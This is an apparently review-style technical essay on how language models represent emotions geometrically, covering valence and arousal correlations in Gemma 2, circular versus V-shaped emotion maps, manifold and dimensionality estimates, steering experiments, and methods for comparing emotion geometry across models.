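To compare a set of emotion vectors with human ratings, researchers calculate the principal components, read off each emotion's position along PC1 and PC2, and correlate those positions with people's average ratings of the same words. In the toy model, excitement, contentment and misery sit at 1, 1 and −2 on PC1. If people rated them 9, 7 and 2 for pleasantness, the correlation would be .96. It would fall short of 1 because excitement and contentment have the same position on PC1, but people rated excitement as more pleasant.

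Principal component analysis doesn't determine which end of a component is positive, so misery could just as well have landed at the positive end. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell fixed the directions in advance, with *cheerful* at the positive end of PC1 and *furious* at the positive end of PC2. For six versions of Gemma 2, he later chose each axis's direction so that it correlated positively with its human rating. This can slightly inflate a weak result. With 45 emotions, an axis unrelated to arousal would show an average correlation of about .12 instead of 0.

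### Six models and 45 rated emotions

Hollowell calculated the components from all 171 vectors, then compared them with Russell and Mehrabian's human ratings for the 45 emotions those ratings covered. To pass, a model needed both correlations to beat chance and the arousal correlation to be the weaker of the two. He tested against chance by shuffling the ratings among the emotions 5,000 times, allowing at most 2 percent of the shuffled sets to do as well as the real one. All six models passed. The unexplained shares in the table are 1 minus the squared correlation.

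| Gemma 2 model | PC1 with valence | Valence variance unexplained | PC2 with arousal | Arousal variance unexplained | Vector variance on PC1 and PC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base | .71 | 49% | .50 | 75% | 44% |
| 2B instruct | .76 | 42% | .36 | 87% | 45% |
| 9B base | .72 | 49% | .58 | 67% | 44% |
| 9B instruct | .78 | 40% | .55 | 69% | 43% |
| 27B base | .72 | 48% | .67 | 55% | 40% |
| 27B instruct | .77 | 40% | .58 | 67% | 40% |

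The pass mark is low, at a correlation of about .35 for 45 emotions, and the 2B instruct model only just reaches it on arousal. The test also requires arousal to be the weaker axis, which is odd because a model that matched people's arousal ratings better than their valence ratings would have failed. Hollowell took that requirement from the pattern he had seen in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the 27B base model, so it tests resemblance to those models more than to people.

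Claude's correlations, .81 for valence and .66 for arousal, are only a rough reference point. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell resampled the 45 emotions and got 95 percent intervals for Gemma's correlations of .54 to .85 for valence and .48 to .80 for arousal. Both of Claude's figures fall within the corresponding intervals, so there is no good evidence that Claude matches people better or worse than Gemma does. The valence interval means that PC1 could share anywhere from 29 to 72 percent of its variance with the ratings. Hollowell also noticed that Claude's most pleasant emotions form a separate clump at one end of the published plot, which can raise a correlation even if the emotions are not ordered any better.

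In the 27B base model, PC1 correlates with arousal at only −.13 and PC2 with valence at −.02, so the two components aren't just different blends of valence and arousal.

The main axes also match two other sets of human ratings. Hollowell repeated the comparison with the Warriner norms, which cover 126 of the 171 emotions, and with NRC-VAD, a newer lexicon that covers 161. For arousal in the 27B base model, the correlation was .67 with the original ratings, which 300 people gave on Russell and Mehrabian's scales in the 1970s, .64 with NRC-VAD, and .50 with Warriner. These are all clear relationships, but the Warriner correlation leaves 75 percent of the variance in the ratings unexplained.

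### Model size and instruction tuning

Before extracting vectors from the other five models, Hollowell preregistered his predictions and a minimum difference of .15 for two correlations to count as different. He expected both correlations to rise with model size and with instruction tuning.

Between the 2B and 27B models, the correlation for valence rose by only .01, while the correlation for arousal rose by .17 in the base models and .22 in the instruct models. Both arousal rises exceed the threshold, but neither was significant in the preregistered test (p = .24 and .20). That test was too strict, because it treated the two correlations as if they came from different sets of emotions. When Hollowell resampled the same 45 emotions for both models, the rises were far larger than expected by chance. However, he hadn't preregistered this second analysis, and it can't fix the problem with layers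 described earlier. Reading the 2B models one layer later shrinks the arousal rise to .01 in the base models and .12 in the instruct models. The broader rating sets also give smaller rises, of .06 to .08 in the base models and about .13 in the instruct models.

Instruction tuning raised the valence correlation by .05 or .06 at every size. It lowered the arousal correlation by .14, .02 and .09, the opposite of what Hollowell predicted. All of these changes are below his threshold of .15, but he based that threshold on the same overly strict assumption. When he allowed for the shared emotions, the interval was .03 to .09 for the average rise in valence and .04 to .13 for the average fall in arousal. The other rating sets gave changes in the same directions. Tuning therefore probably makes Gemma 2 match people slightly better on valence and slightly worse on arousal, but the changes are too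 small to alter the overall pattern.

### What the two axes leave out

The match with Russell's two axes, valence and arousal, seems to cover about a fifth of the variance among a model's emotion vectors. In the 27B base model, PC1 accounts for 27 percent of that variance and shares 52 percent of its own variance with the valence ratings, which gives about 14 percent of the total. PC2 accounts for 13 percent and shares 45 percent of its own variance with the arousal ratings, which adds about 6. The sum is 20 percent, and the same calculation from the table gives between 19 and 22 percent for the other five models. These estimates are rough because they assume that the 45 rated emotions are typical of all 171 and ignore any valence or arousal information on later components.

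The components beyond PC1 and PC2 also help distinguish one emotion from another. Hollowell used four fifths of the emotions to fit the rotation and rescaling that best maps the 2B base model's vectors onto the 27B base model's, then checked whether each remaining emotion landed nearest its own counterpart. All of them did. When he kept only two components of the 2B vectors, the correct counterpart typically ranked 17th out of 171. With ten components, 74 percent of emotions landed nearest their counterparts, and with forty, 99 percent did. When he removed the PC1–PC2 plane from both models and kept everything else, 96.5 percent still did.

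Unsurprisingly, hundreds of dimensions identify emotions better than two do. The result also shows that both models have much the same structure outside the valence–arousal plane, but not whether that structure is emotional. Stories about jealousy involve rivals, and stories about nostalgia involve the past, so the remaining components may encode typical situations and vocabulary. They may also encode the distinctions that psychologists such as Fontaine et al. and Cowen and Keltner say two axes miss. Hollowell suggests predicting human ratings and the identity of each emotion from the leading components alone and then from the others alone, which would be a first step.

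### Why arousal is weaker

Arousal is more likely than valence to be split across components. In the 27B base model, PC1 explains 27 percent of the variance, PC2 explains 13.4 percent and PC3 explains 11.6 percent. Because PC2 and PC3 explain similar amounts, a direction that tracks arousal can easily fall between them. If it lies at 45 degrees to each, each component has only about 70 percent of that direction's correlation with arousal ratings.

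The figure for the 2B instruct model is probably low because much of its information about arousal is on PC3. PC2 and PC3 together predict arousal at .73 to .75 in all six models, but in this one PC2 alone reaches only .36. If the two components are uncorrelated across the 45 rated emotions, PC3 would need a correlation of about .63 to make up the difference, and it would be the better candidate for the model's arousal axis. The same reasoning casts doubt on the effect of size. In the base models, adding PC3 to PC2 improves the prediction of arousal by .23 at 2B, .15 at 9B and .08 at 27B, so larger models may simply have more of the same information on PC2.

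The near-tie also makes the result sensitive to the list of emotions. Sun and colleagues (2026) used 27 emotions in three instruct models and found a component that correlated with valence at up to .89, but none that correlated with arousal above .54. To test whether the short list was responsible, Hollowell drew random sets of 27 emotions from his own 171 (*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*). Arousal moved off PC2 in two thirds of these sets, and the median correlation with PC2 fell from .67 to .43. Results also varied between longer lists. When Hollowell recalculated the components from the 161 emotions in NRC-VAD, arousal was on PC2 in five of the six models, but with the 126 in Warriner, it was there in only two.

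The match with human ratings also varies by layer. In the 27B base model, the correlation between PC1 and valence starts at around .5 in the early layers and averages .74 across layers 27 to 34. With the direction of PC2 held fixed, its correlation with arousal is −.28 at layer 10, .47 at layer 17 and −.38 at layer 25. It stays positive from layer 27 onwards and peaks at .74 in layer 38.

Noise in the human ratings could lower the arousal correlations, since people may agree less about how activated a jealous person is than about how unpleasant jealousy is. If the ratings of two similar groups correlated at only .70 on arousal, a perfect arousal axis would be expected to correlate with the ratings at about .84, the square root of .70. Noise of that size wouldn't explain a correlation of .36. It also can't explain why the correlation changes between layers and models, because Hollowell compares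 them all with the same 45 ratings. He also reached .89 by fitting a combination of several components to the arousal ratings. If that combination does as well on emotions outside the fit, the ratings must be fairly reliable.

Finally, arousal may depend more on context than valence does. The word *grief*, for example, is unpleasant in almost any sentence, but a grieving person may be agitated or calm depending on what is happening. Hollowell raises this idea but says his tests can't confirm it or rule it out.

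### Fitting both axes at once

*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) compared models with human ratings using Reddit comments instead of generated stories. The comments came from GoEmotions, a dataset in which people labeled each comment with one of 27 emotions or as neutral. Choi and Weber asked Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to choose the right label for each comment, and kept the activations from correct answers. Gemma was right about 19 percent of the time and Mistral about 14 percent, so they kept few activations.

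For each pair of emotions, the researchers trained a classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart and treated its accuracy as the distance between the emotions. They then used multidimensional scaling, which turns a table of distances into a map, to place the emotions on a plane. They rotated and rescaled this map to best fit the valence and arousal ratings in ANEW. They then compared the fit with 2,000 fits to shuffled labels.

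The real labels fitted significantly better in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and in 17 of Mistral's 32, including all of Mistral's last 14. At the usual 5 percent level, chance would produce about two such layers in each model. Many of the Mistral layers that failed are probably early ones, where the classifiers could barely separate the emotions. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the 36 results for Gemma are far from independent. In the much larger LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, 34 of 80 layers passed.

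These results are better evidence about valence than about arousal. The test gives a single score for the whole map, and a map that ordered the emotions perfectly by valence and randomly by arousal would still score better than nearly every shuffled version. The comparison also covered at most 17 emotions, because ANEW has ratings for only 17 of the 28 categories.

The human labels could also produce some of the match. If readers find it hard to tell joy from excitement, the comments under those two labels will be similar, and any classifier, even one that only counts words, will struggle to separate them. The distances would then resemble human judgments whatever the language model had learned. Choi and Weber reduced this risk by using only comments whose raters agreed. They also report that their main findings hold when they replace the classifiers with the cosine distance between average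 activations, so those findings don't depend on the classifiers. But they still grouped the comments by human label to compute those averages. A better control would run the whole procedure on word counts from the same comments and measure how well the resulting map fits ANEW.

### Whether another name would fit

Naming an axis after looking at it makes a match easier to find. Suppose a researcher checks ten components that are unrelated to arousal and reports the one that correlates most strongly with arousal ratings. That correlation will typically be about .28 with 45 rated emotions and about .45 with 17. Hollowell decided beforehand that PC1 should match valence and PC2 should match arousal, so his correlations aren't inflated in this way. However, he didn't compare "arousal" with other names for PC2, so another name might fit better.

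Dominance is the obvious alternative to arousal as a label for PC2. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* reports that Reichman, Avsian and Heck found leading components in other open models that looked like valence and dominance. Their reading was qualitative, but the emotions at the ends of Hollowell's PC2 are also ambiguous between arousal and dominance. In the 27B base model, *playful*, *outraged* and *indignant* are at one end and *nostalgic*, *serene* and *depressed* at the other. *Outraged* fits either label, since anger is high in both arousal and control. *Terrified*, *hysterical* and *frightened* count against arousal, because they are surely among the most agitated emotions on the list but mark the unpleasant end of PC1 instead of the high end of PC2. *Serene* fits arousal better, since it is at the low end of PC2 and calm people usually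 feel in control.

PC2 correlates with arousal at .67, but it could correlate just as highly with dominance. The Russell and Mehrabian, NRC-VAD and Warriner datasets all include dominance ratings that could be used to check. Hollowell lists dominance among the problems he left open and suggests PC3 as the natural candidate. Testing PC2 would be just as useful, since a higher correlation with dominance than with arousal would support the order that Fontaine et al. found in people, with potency ahead of arousal.

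### A fairer comparison

Correlating PC1 and PC2 with valence and arousal can show that Russell's two axes are present, but not that they describe the model better than another account would. Testing that requires comparing the accounts on the same data.

Researchers could test dimensional accounts by having people rate all 171 emotions for valence, arousal, potency and unpredictability. They would use the ratings to predict a model's emotion vectors, and score the predictions only on emotions left out of the fitting, because four scales always fit the included emotions at least as well as two. If potency and unpredictability didn't improve the predictions, Russell's two dimensions, valence and arousal, would be enough. If removing potency worsened the predictions more than removing arousal did, the model would look more like the four-dimensional map of Fontaine et al. Jackson and colleagues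 made this kind of comparison across language families by removing one property at a time.

Testing Cowen and Keltner's categories would require individual texts, because averaging each emotion into one vector leaves no variation within a category such as awe to predict. Readers could rate each text both on general scales and on a list of categories, as Cowen and Keltner's viewers did with videos. Researchers could then check which set of ratings better predicts a model's activations on new texts. They could also use the same data to test Barrett's claim that instances of one emotion vary widely.

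Either version would need word counts as a baseline, to show how much the ratings predict about the text itself. Neither Hollowell nor Choi and Weber ran such a comparison, and both measured their models only against valence and arousal. The dimensional version would be easy to run, at least for dominance, because Hollowell has released the vectors for all six Gemma 2 models and the ratings already exist.

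## Whether the structure is a flat subspace, a circle or a curved manifold

The correlations with human ratings don't show whether a model's emotion vectors fill a flat region, gather in clumps, lie around Russell's circle or follow a curved surface. The shape matters when researchers average, add or subtract the vectors, because they assume that the points between two emotions also represent emotions.

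### Subspaces and manifolds

A linear subspace is the set of all weighted sums of one or more directions. One direction gives a line through the origin, and two give a plane unless they lie along the same line. The dimension of a subspace is the smallest number of directions needed to generate it. A subspace that contains two points also contains the whole straight line through them.

A manifold is a continuous set of points that looks flat close up. Its dimension is the number of coordinates needed to distinguish a point from nearby points. The Earth's surface curves through three dimensions, but it is a two-dimensional manifold because latitude and longitude are enough to locate a point on it.

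On a circle of radius 1, the point at angle θ has the coordinates (cos θ, sin θ). The angle alone locates each point, so the circle is a one-dimensional manifold. But the smallest subspace that contains the circle is the whole plane, because weighted sums of the points at 0° and 90°, (1, 0) and (0, 1), give every point in the plane. The midpoint between those two points, (.5, .5), is in the plane but not on the circle, because its distance from the center is only .71. The distance between the two points is also longer along the circle (1.57) than in a straight line (1.41).

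A plane is the simplest kind of manifold, but points that lie in a plane may not form a manifold, since they could be three separate clumps. Points along a one-dimensional curve may also need a large subspace to contain them, because the curve can twist through many dimensions. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) distinguishes a manifold from the subspace that contains it. It defines a representation manifold as the set of points that results when each value of a concept gets its own point in activation space and nearby values get nearby points. A range of values such as time becomes a curve, a cycle becomes a loop, and a two-dimensional range becomes a sheet. The smallest subspace that contains the manifold can have a much larger dimension than the manifold itself.

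Representing a concept along a curve could help a model pick out intermediate values. Later layers mostly read activations through weighted sums, as Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) point out in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. If arousal ran along a straight line from calm to agitated, any weighted sum would only rise or only fall along the line, so none could respond most strongly to moderate arousal. If arousal instead ran along a quarter of the unit circle, the sum *x* + *y* would be 1 at both ends and 1.41 in the middle, so it would be highest for moderate arousal.

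### What a set of averages can show

The claim that emotions occupy a linear subspace is informative only if the subspace is small, because every finite set of vectors lies in some subspace. Hollowell's 171 emotion vectors add up to zero, so they span at most 170 of the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's activations. A plane is too small to describe them, since PC1 and PC2 hold less than half of the variance.

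A much higher share would still show only that the vectors are approximately flat. Points spread evenly along a quarter of a circle have 96 percent of their variance along a straight line. The other 4 percent comes entirely from the bend, and a researcher who dismissed it as noise would conclude that the points form a line.

Averages are even weaker evidence that a surface is continuous. Modell and colleagues note that if a concept has a fixed number of separate values, its representation is the same number of separate points. One can always draw a smooth curve or sheet through those points, so doing so is not evidence that the model uses the positions between them. For example, the average vectors for *nervous* and *terrified* don't show whether the representations of texts about intermediate degrees of fear lie along a path between the two or fall at one or the other.

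The 171 points are also too sparse to trace most surfaces. They could form a grid of about 13 by 13 on a two-dimensional sheet, but a four-dimensional grid would have fewer than four points in each direction. Averaging can move a point off the surface. If the texts about one emotion are spread evenly over a quarter of the unit circle, their average lies 0.90 from the centre, inside the curve.

### Two ways to count dimensions

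Hollowell used two measures that answer different questions. The participation ratio estimates how many principal components effectively share the variance. To calculate it, one adds up the variances of all the components, squares the sum, and divides by the sum of the squared variances:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

In the two-number toy model, where the variances were in the ratio 6 to 2, this gives 64/40, or 1.6. The result is 1 if one component has all the variance and 2 if two components share it equally.

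TwoNN estimates how many dimensions the points span locally, using only the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. When points are scattered along a line, the second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first. The typical ratio falls to 1.41 on a sheet and 1.19 in four dimensions, because the space around a point grows faster with distance in higher dimensions. TwoNN calculates the dimension from the observed ratios.

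| Gemma 2 size | Participation ratio, base | Participation ratio, instruct | TwoNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 6.9 | 6.9 | about 4.3 |
| 9B | 7.3 | 7.6 | about 4.3 |
| 27B | 8.4 | 8.3 | about 4.3 |

Points around a circle would have a participation ratio of 2 and a TwoNN estimate of about 1. Gemma 2 shows the same kind of gap, which might mean that the emotions lie on a four-dimensional surface that curves through seven or eight dimensions, and that the surface curves more in larger models.

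The numbers can't support that yet. Hollowell didn't preregister either measure or calculate its uncertainty. Even under ideal conditions, 171 points would give TwoNN a standard error of about .3, so its estimate is compatible with a dimension anywhere from about 3.6 to 5. TwoNN also assumes that the points are a random sample from a continuous region, which is part of what must be shown to establish a manifold. A list of emotion words isn't a random sample. It contains near-synonyms such as *afraid* and *frightened*, so many emotions have one unusually close neighbour, which lowers the estimate whatever shape the vectors form.

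The participation ratio gives little weight to small components, which can still matter. Even ten components weren't enough to match every emotion between the 2B and 27B models, so a ratio of 7 doesn't mean that seven directions contain all the information. A useful control would be to run TwoNN on 171 random points drawn from a flat cloud with the same variance on each component as the original data. If it again returned about 4.3, curvature wouldn't be needed to explain the gap between 4.3 and 7.

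### A V or a circle

Choi and Weber's maps of emotions in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B are V-shaped, with neutral near the corner, pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant ones along the other. Some psychologists now prefer this shape to Russell's circle, because strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant emotions both tend to be arousing.

Choi and Weber looked for curvature by comparing two ways of drawing the map. Multidimensional scaling preserves the straight-line distances between emotions as closely as possible. Isomap links each emotion to its nearest neighbours, then measures the distance between any two by the shortest route along the links. If the points lie densely on a curved surface, these routes follow the surface, and Isomap can unroll it.

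They scored the maps on trustworthiness, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high if neighbours on the map were also neighbours in the original data. On one-dimensional maps, Isomap scored higher by a median of .16 in Gemma and .13 in Mistral. With two or more dimensions, the two methods differed by less than .03. A V-shaped arrangement would explain this, because Isomap can straighten a V into a single line, while a flat two-dimensional map can show it without straightening. Isomap also produced a smooth one-dimensional order from the human valence and arousal ratings alone, so the bend may arise because the ratings themselves tend to form a V.

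Choi and Weber also divided the route lengths by the straight-line distances. The middle 80 percent of these ratios ranged from 1.00 to 1.80 in Gemma and from 0.80 to 1.42 in Mistral. On a circle, the ratio is 1.11 for points a quarter turn apart and 1.57 for opposite points. They conclude that the space is almost flat, with a modest bend.

The ratios may not measure curvature. No route can be shorter than a straight line, so the values below 1 must come from the approximations. High values can arise without any curvature when there are so few emotions (20 in Gemma and 16 in Mistral). For example, if three emotions are all at distance 1 from each other and the graph leaves out one link, the route between the two unlinked emotions has length 2, even though three points always lie in a flat plane.

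Choi and Weber's participation ratios, about 17 in Gemma and between 9 and 14 in Mistral, look very different from Hollowell's. The maximum possible values are 19 and 15, so Gemma's is close to its maximum. The distance measure probably explains much of this. In Gemma, the classifier accuracies used as distances averaged above .9 in every layer. Most distances were therefore nearly equal, and 20 equidistant points need all 19 dimensions. Choi and Weber attribute the high values to noise and variation unrelated to the task, and don't claim to have found a low-dimensional manifold.

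Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) report a circle instead in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*. They studied Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. They computed a vector for each of 27 emotions by averaging last-token activations on Reddit comments labelled with that emotion and subtracting the average on neutral comments. They also asked each model to rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal. Then they used regression to find the combinations of principal components that best predicted these ratings, and projected the emotion vectors onto the plane spanned by the resulting valence and arousal axes.

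The circularity score is the emotions' average distance from the centre of a fitted circle, divided by the standard deviation of those distances. A perfect circle would score infinity because those distances would not vary. The models scored 4.08, 3.13 and 2.76, each at a single layer.

These scores are low for a ring. Points that fill a disc evenly would score about 2.83, which is higher than one of the three models' scores and not far below another's. Sun and colleagues don't compare their scores with those of a disc or any other shape. Even a high score wouldn't be enough to show a ring, because the score doesn't depend on where the points sit around the circle. Emotions in a few tight clumps at equal distances from the centre would score very well, and any three points that aren't in a line lie exactly on some circle. For example, the toy vectors for excitement, contentment and misery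 lie on a circle of radius 1.67.

The axes could also produce the pattern. In Llama, positions along them correlate with the model's own ratings at .97 for valence and .87 for arousal, so the plot largely reproduces those ratings. If the ratings of 27 words form a rough ring, so will the projected vectors. Sun and colleagues say that their method doesn't strictly guarantee a circle, which is true, but it could still strongly favor one. When they projected 44,728 single words onto the same axes, the correlation with human ratings was .71 for valence but only .23 for arousal. Arousal, the axis needed to turn a line into a ring, therefore has less support outside the original 27 emotions, although single words may also carry little information about arousal.

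One group found a V and the other a circle, though both took their texts from GoEmotions. That dataset has no label for being calm, bored or sleepy, so the bottom of Russell's circle is nearly empty, leaving an open arc that is hard to tell apart from a V. The groups also treated neutral differently, which adds to the difference in shape. Choi and Weber plotted it as a separate point, while Sun and colleagues subtracted it from everything else. A fair test between the two shapes would need plenty of calm and tired texts, both pleasant and unpleasant.

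### Training a circle into a model

Yamauchi and Aizawa (2026) built a circle of emotions into existing models, rather than looking for one already there, and measured the drawbacks. Their paper, *Are Emotions Arranged in a Circle?*, was published at the ACL conference as *Mapping the Circumplex of Affect*. They spaced 12 emotions evenly around a circle, added one layer to each of six models, and trained it to place texts according to their emotion. In most of the models, only the added layer changed.

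The SINCERE training objective pushes texts with different emotions apart, regardless of how different the emotions are. Yamauchi and Aizawa designed another objective, which trains the model to make the cosine similarity between two texts equal the cosine of the angle between their emotions on the circle. The circle has 12 emotions spaced 30 degrees apart, so texts about neighbouring emotions should have a cosine similarity of .87, and texts about opposite emotions should have one of −1.

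They scored the results in two ways. The first score, from 0 to 1, measures how well automatic clustering of new texts recovers the emotion labels. The second is the correlation between distances in the model and distances in their version of the circumplex, which puts extra distance between pleasant and unpleasant emotions. The table gives the results with an ordinary extra layer, averaged over four datasets.

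| Model | Training | Clustering | Match to circumplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| mE5 | None | .34 | .57 |
| | SINCERE | .76 | .32 |
| | Circle | .72 | .76 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | None | .50 | .52 |
| | SINCERE | .76 | .31 |
| | Circle | .64 | .75 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | .09 | .22 |
| | SINCERE | .73 | .36 |
| | Circle | .58 | .73 |

The circle made the embeddings easier to interpret because their distances matched the psychological model and a two-dimensional plot showed a clear ring. Clustering also stayed stable when Yamauchi and Aizawa kept only a few principal components. The circle did about as well as the alternatives with few emotion labels, but did worse with more labels or more dimensions.

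Yamauchi and Aizawa attribute the loss to the lack of room on a circle. In a space with many dimensions, 12 emotions can all be at right angles to each other. On a circle, neighbours are 30 degrees apart, so the boundary between two neighbours is only 15 degrees from the centre of each. With 171 emotions, neighbours would be about 2 degrees apart.

This experiment can't show what shape a model develops by itself, because the researchers imposed the circle, but it does show why a pure circle is unlikely. A model that predicts text has to tell *jealous* from *resentful*, and it couldn't do that with only a circle. It could still keep a rough circle in two of its dimensions and use the others for finer distinctions, much as Hollowell's results suggest for the valence and arousal plane.

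### Curves that researchers have confirmed

The evidence for curved structure is much better for some other concepts. Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Modell and colleagues plotted these circles in three dimensions for Mistral 7B and saw that they also bend up and down, which the original flat plots did not show. In GPT-2 small, they found that the years of the twentieth century lie along a winding curve, and that their order along it matches their true order with a rank correlation above .99.

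With continuous concepts, researchers can use far more than a few dozen points. Modell gave Llama 2 7B the names of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. He then searched for functions of the release date that a weighted sum of the activations could predict. If the model represented dates along a straight line, the only such function would be the date itself. He examined the five best functions, and after a rotation they roughly separated the decades. The model therefore uses several dimensions to represent time, which is one-dimensional.

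Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested whether a model uses such curves. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged its activations for each correct answer. They drew a smooth curve through these averages and a second curve through the model's output probabilities, then compared distances along the two curves. They also steered the model from one answer to another, either along the first curve or in a straight line. The last two columns of the table show how far the steered outputs strayed from the model's natural outputs.

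| Task | Correlation with output distances, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Straying, steered along the curve | Straying, steered straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | .99 | .89 | .34 | .93 |
| Months | .89 | .53 | .36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | .999 | .71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | .999 | .36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The correlations are partly due to how the distances are measured. Two curves that pass through the same items in the same order tend to give similar distances, because both add up the steps between the same neighbours. The steering results are better evidence. Steering along the curve moved the model's answer from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday, but steering along the straight path made it jump between days that aren't adjacent. Wurgaft and colleagues also worked in reverse, searching for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs. In all four tasks,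 the path they found followed the curve more closely than a straight line did.

They got similar results for surfaces, which are closer to what valence and arousal would form. They arranged words in a 5 by 5 grid and gave the model random walks over it. The model developed a curved sheet, and they could move along its rows and columns separately.

### Tests for a curved surface of emotions

Emotion researchers could borrow most of these methods, but they would need different texts. Hollowell's stories and the GoEmotions comments are labeled by emotion but not rated for intensity. To trace a path, researchers would need the same scene at many levels of intensity, from mild irritation to fury, and human readers to confirm the order. They could build the path from half of the scenes and check whether texts from the other half fall along it in the right order, much as Modell fitted his functions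 of release date to half the works and tested them on the rest.

A bittersweet story should lie on the straight line between joy and sadness if the structure is flat, and off it if the structure is curved. But Hollowell and Choi and Weber both average activations over many tokens. If half of a story's tokens are joyful and half are sad, the average will tend to land near the midpoint whether the structure is flat or curved. A fair test would have to measure activations at single tokens in texts where both feelings are present at once.

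Choi and Weber have some evidence that activations can lie between emotions. Comments that a model mislabeled usually had activations closer to the boundary between the true emotion and the chosen one than correctly labeled comments did. But distance from a boundary is only one coordinate, so it doesn't show whether these activations lie on the straight line between two emotions or far off to one side.

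To test for a loop, one can connect all points within a certain distance of each other, increase that distance step by step, and look for a hole that opens early and closes late. A ring has such a hole, while a disc and a V don't. Random scatter also produces holes when there are few points, so one would need to compare the result with random clouds of the same size. In Russell's model, however, neutral is at the centre of the circle, and mild emotions should be closer to neutral than strong ones. Texts of every intensity would then fill the disc and hide the hole, even if the averages for strong emotions formed a perfect ring.

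The same problem affects steering. No day of the week lies in the middle of the weekday circle, so a straight path across it leads to unnatural outputs. A straight path from joy to misery, however, may pass through weaker joy, neutral and mild sadness, which are all normal states. Neutral lies on the straight path across the middle of Russell's ring, but on the curve itself in Choi and Weber's V. The route that should give more natural text therefore depends on which shape is correct.

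Choi and Weber tested a version of this with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. They steered it towards joy or anger, either directly or through neutral, and had three people rate 20 sentences from each condition. If the V is right, going through neutral should have kept the text more coherent. For anger, coherence was 2.5 out of 10 on the direct route and 2.4 through neutral, although the share of recognisable English words rose from 46 to 53 percent. For joy, coherence was 8.7 on the direct route and 8.2 through neutral. They call the result inconclusive. Anger could hardly have given a clear result, because both routes produced mostly broken text full of swearing. The model may also never have passed through neutral, because adding the two vectors at the same layer has the same effect as adding their sum.

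Even a clear failure of straight-line steering wouldn't prove that a surface is curved. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) supports a curved surface for one numerical task. Steering a model in a straight line between two bell-shaped predictions, centred on 300 and 700, made the prediction too wide at 500, while steering along the curve kept its shape. But *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) proposes that steering can be unstable even when every concept is a straight direction, because concepts overlap. The same push then helps in some texts and hinders in others. Its experiments cover 100 concepts and several models.

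*Curveball Steering* (2026) measures how the best steering direction for each of eight concepts, including sadness and excitement, changes across activation space. The evidence for separate local directions was clearer for behavioural concepts such as power-seeking than for linguistic traits, which include the two emotions. A stronger experiment on a small model would fit a surface to texts graded for valence, arousal and intensity, then compare steering along the surface with steering straight across it, using pushes weak enough to keep the text fluent. If readers found the text from steering along the surface more natural, and the surface also predicted where new texts fall, a manifold would capture structure that a flat subspace misses.

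## How alike the emotion geometry is in different small models

If emotion geometry is universal, separately trained models from different developers should arrange their emotion vectors in much the same way. Researchers can test this by comparing relationships within each model, such as whether fear lies close to anger and far from joy in both. They can't directly compare one model's vector for fear with another's, because models may use different numbers of dimensions. Gemma 2 2B represents each token with 2,304 numbers and Llama 3.2 3B with 3,072. Even when two models use the same number, the tenth dimension in one doesn't correspond to the tenth in the other.

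### Three ways to compare two models

Suppose two models represent each of four emotions with two numbers. In model A, the first number is valence and the second is arousal. Model B is the same except that the second numbers for anger and sadness are swapped, so anger has low arousal and sadness has high arousal.

| Emotion | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | (1, .5) | (1, .5) |
| Calm | (1, −.5) | (1, −.5) |
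| Angry | (−1, .5) | (−1, −.5) |
| Sad | (−1, −.5) | (−1, .5) |

One method is to correlate the two models' similarity tables. Four emotions make six pairs, with these cosines:

| Pair | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Happy and calm | .6 | .6 |
| Angry and sad | .6 | .6 |
| Happy and angry | −.6 | −1 |
| Calm and sad | −.6 | −1 |
| Happy and sad | −1 | −.6 |
| Calm and angry | −1 | −.6 |

The Pearson correlation between the two columns is .88, although the models differ completely in which unpleasant emotion they represent as agitated. The correlation is still high because emotions of the same valence are similar in both models, which accounts for most of the variation in the table. The Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the entries, is .50. Neither correlation depends on the lengths of the vectors, the rotation of one model relative to the other, or the average and spread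 of the cosines.

Procrustes alignment finds the rotation or reflection, plus one overall rescaling, that best fits model B's emotions onto model A's. It preserves every angle within model B, so it can't move angry and sad separately. The best fit to all four emotions leaves 36 percent of the variance unexplained. A stricter test fits the map to three emotions and then applies it to the fourth. When each emotion is held out in turn, all four land nearest the wrong emotion in model A, with sad next to angry and happy next to calm.

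A map between two models' emotion vectors should be tested on emotions left out of the fit, because a fit to all of them can make the models look much more alike than they are. If six emotion vectors are equally long and at right angles to each other in both models, some rotation will match them perfectly, even with scrambled labels. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), which covers models that process images as well as text, therefore gives two scores for its six emotions. One comes from a map fitted to all six. The other comes from a map fitted to five and tested on the sixth, and the researchers compare this score with those they get after shuffling the emotion labels and refitting.

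Unrestricted linear regression predicts each of one model's numbers from a weighted sum of the other's, so it can stretch some directions and shrink others. Suppose model B also has a faint third number, .01 for happy and angry and −.01 for calm and sad. This barely changes model B's cosines, but a regression can keep the first number, drop the second and multiply the third by 50, which reproduces model A exactly. Testing on held-out emotions doesn't prevent this, because the faint number is a real feature of model B. Regression therefore shows whether two models contain the same information, but not whether that information is equally prominent in both.

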